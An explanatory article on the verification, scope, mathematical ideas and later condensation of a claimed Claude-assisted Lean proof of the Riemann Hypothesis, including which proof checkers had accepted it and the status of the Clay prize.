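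The isolated rebuild matters because compiling a Lean file runs the file's own code. On the first day nobody had rebuilt the archive in a sandbox, so hostile code could have downloaded something or tampered with the export on one person's computer. An identical export from a sandbox makes that very unlikely. But code that altered the export in the same way on every machine would also produce matching files. The match therefore shows that everyone was examining the same proof, and the checkers still had to test whether it was valid.

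### Finding the right theorem among 819,000

For the third criterion, the community wrote a short file that contains Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and the comparison function of con-leche, the verified checker, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly this statement. This rules out a changed definition or redefined notation hidden in the archive, which no reader could realistically have found.

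Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, documents the checks on a public page. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he ran con-leche's comparison on all five main theorems and found that they use only Lean's three standard axioms. In particular, none assumes the Riemann Hypothesis under another name. Maier reports that a text search also found no `sorry`, no new axioms and none of the shortcuts that bypass the kernel.

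The communities' certificate covers only the classical Riemann Hypothesis. Comparator-style checks show that the four generalised theorems also match their target statements, but anyone who wants to use one should first read its target statement.

### Which checkers had finished by 22 November

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. A day later, Maier said that two runs of that kernel over the full export hadn't finished, one with the default kernel and one with a variant called "paranoid". The kernel stages of the main Comparator run hadn't finished either, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for that run.

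ENTER.CO's summary of Sutherland's page explains most of the discrepancy. The official kernel had already accepted every module separately, and the unfinished runs were extra checks of the whole export.

| Checker | What it checked | State on 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | all 175,187 modules, separately | accepted |
| Official kernel, default and "paranoid" | full export | still running |
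| nanoda | full export | accepted in about 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | full export | accepted in about 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | full export | accepted |
| lean4lean | all modules | accepted, five of them on a second attempt |

The joint statement therefore went slightly beyond what had been recorded, if it means that the official kernel had finished the whole export in one run. The difference matters little in practice. Checking module by module relies on Lean's compiled files being well formed, and a malicious author might exploit that reliance, but nanoda, con-leche and con-ron had all accepted the export itself.

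The work on Robin's inequality probably narrowed the gap further. Maier says that the combined result had passed a full Comparator run. Such a run normally replays everything the theorem depends on in the official kernel, which here includes the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. If this run did so, only the four generalised theorems had not yet been checked from an export in the official kernel.

None of the delays was a rejection. The five modules that lean4lean had trouble checking had hit a limit on calculation steps, and they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Some checkers bundled with a newer version of Lean couldn't read the older export format.

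Agreement between checkers matters more than usual for this proof because some of its code uses tactics that skip the checks in Lean's front end. Only the kernel can then reject a faulty declaration, and July's soundness bug was of a kind that the front end would normally have caught. But the checkers in the table are not fully independent, since con-ron closely resembles con-leche and lean4lean is partly based on the official kernel.

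The stronger protection comes from con-leche's soundness theorem, which also addresses the concern that Lean's logic itself might be inconsistent. According to the joint statement, con-ron also has such a theorem. ENTER.CO mistakenly extends the guarantee to nanoda, which is an unverified program.

More checkers then accepted the proof, including one written in C# and another in Java. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". That seems right as a judgement about validity, because an error would now have to get past a verified checker and several unverified ones, or lie in a statement that people had studied for more than a year.

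### Dirichlet L-functions and nothing wider

Alpöge's note also claims the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, a name that different mathematicians use for claims of different breadth. His four further theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are variants of the zeta function. One of them is

```
L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + 1/9^s − …
```

The sign is plus when the denominator's base leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and minus when it leaves remainder 3. This function governs how many primes leave each remainder. For example, 11 primes below 100 leave remainder 1 and 13 leave remainder 3. The generalised hypothesis limits how much two such counts can differ, for division by 4 or by any other number.

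The proof does not cover the zeros of many other L-functions, such as those of elliptic curves. Alpöge expects the method to extend to what he calls the Extended Riemann Hypothesis. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Axiom Math announced a partial extension on 29 November, to the Dedekind zeta functions of two families of number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that its Lean code builds and uses the three additional axioms the company had disclosed. These axioms stand for published theorems, and somebody still has to compare the two. An auditor should also look at how the code defines the Dedekind zeta functions, because Mathlib's own `dedekindZeta` is limited.

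### What people know about the argument

The Riemann Hypothesis is a claim about how closely a formula can estimate the number of primes. There are about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and Freedom Bunker notes that a standard formula misses the count by 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to *X* can never be much larger than the square root of *X*. For a trillion, a known consequence of the hypothesis limits the error to about 1.1 million.

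Alpöge traces his argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a similar problem about equations in finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions, Stepanov built a nonzero polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, just as (*x* − 1)³ has a triple zero at *x* = 1. A nonzero polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero *m* times, there are at most *d*/*m* solutions.

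Calculus detects such repeated zeros, because a triple zero of the polynomial is also a zero of its first two derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over directly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces passages of the note in which Alpöge says that ideas from a simplified version of the problem led him and Claude to a substitute, a chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts are operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. Each lift imitates multiplicity, and Claude proposed a chain of length √*X* for a sum over primes up to *X*.

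Alpöge admits in the note that he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he says that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". He adds that the Lean code should settle any doubt. The code does settle whether the theorem is true, but not whether the note describes the proof correctly.

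Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has gone further towards an explanation. According to Root.cz, he breaks the basic argument into 15 steps and connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These requirements conflict, since a nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000. Divisibility seems to play the same role here as repeated zeros do in Stepanov's method.

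Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein's second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. He wrote it with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and several intermediate results still lack a proof that people can follow.

### The 250,000 pages

Alpöge wrote in his note that he had published only Lean because a prose version would be unreadable "slop". In a footnote, he added that he had tried to produce one anyway and "hit 250,000+ pages". News reports repeated this as the length of the written proof, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the claim itself.

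On 23 November Alpöge wrote that the figure of 250,000 pages had been a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he finds large numbers extremely funny and hadn't expected anyone to take this one literally. His explanation leaves unclear whether he ever generated a text of about that length. Either way, he says he couldn't have produced anything readable, so there is no reason to think he is withholding a usable exposition. The figure had meanwhile spread to other reports. IT之家, for example, reprinted an estimate, based on that figure, that a shortened proof would fill fewer than 1,300 pages.

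In the same post he conceded that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Some people took this as doubt about the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports his puzzled reply that he wasn't questioning it, since it had passed verification days earlier. Redundant lemmas make a proof tedious to read but can't invalidate it.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to shorten the archive by deleting whatever the main theorems don't use. IT之家 reports that their project, rh-trim, could remove only about 8% this way, and the reduced version never compiled. Their analysis found that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that Mathlib lacks.

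Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic succeeded on 25 November by rewriting the proof with Claude. Sernau says he expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result back into definitions. This exposed repetition that had been hidden across separate files. Some parts needed completely new arguments, such as one connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a problem about certain number systems.

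They published two versions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines of code, less than 0.5% of the original's length. The readable one has about 300,000 lines and comes with documentation and a reading guide. If Mathlib is already compiled, the new proof builds in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

Both versions prove the same five theorems as the original. Their arguments differ from the original's, so the earlier checks don't apply to them, and Sernau's team ran the checks again. Lean's kernel, Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accepted the new proof. Techno-Science adds that Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November and that Sutherland's independent checks also succeeded. At the beginning of December, Root.cz still described the checking of the original as ongoing, but an auditor who wants to know whether the hypothesis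 is true no longer has to wait for it.

The shorter proof is also more practical for a person to read. At a minute a line, its 76,000 lines would take about 160 eight-hour days. But Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and when the new versions came out, no mathematician had read either from beginning to end. The guide may be good, but it needs the same scrutiny as any other machine-written explanation.

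Longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language have also appeared. Root.cz mentions one of 1,687 pages from the rh-lean-roadmap project and one of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Both link their arguments to the Lean proof. AI did a substantial part of the work on both, and neither has had a complete independent review by people. In November, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but noted that no human yet understood it. The new accounts are a start toward human understanding of the proof, but specialists will need much longer to work through them than the checkers needed for the export.

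### The million-dollar prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

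Bridson called the announcement historic, but in a statement in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* he warned that the road to real understanding would be long and difficult. Under the present rules, the two-year period can't begin until somebody publishes a paper, and Alpöge says he wants to understand the argument properly before writing one.
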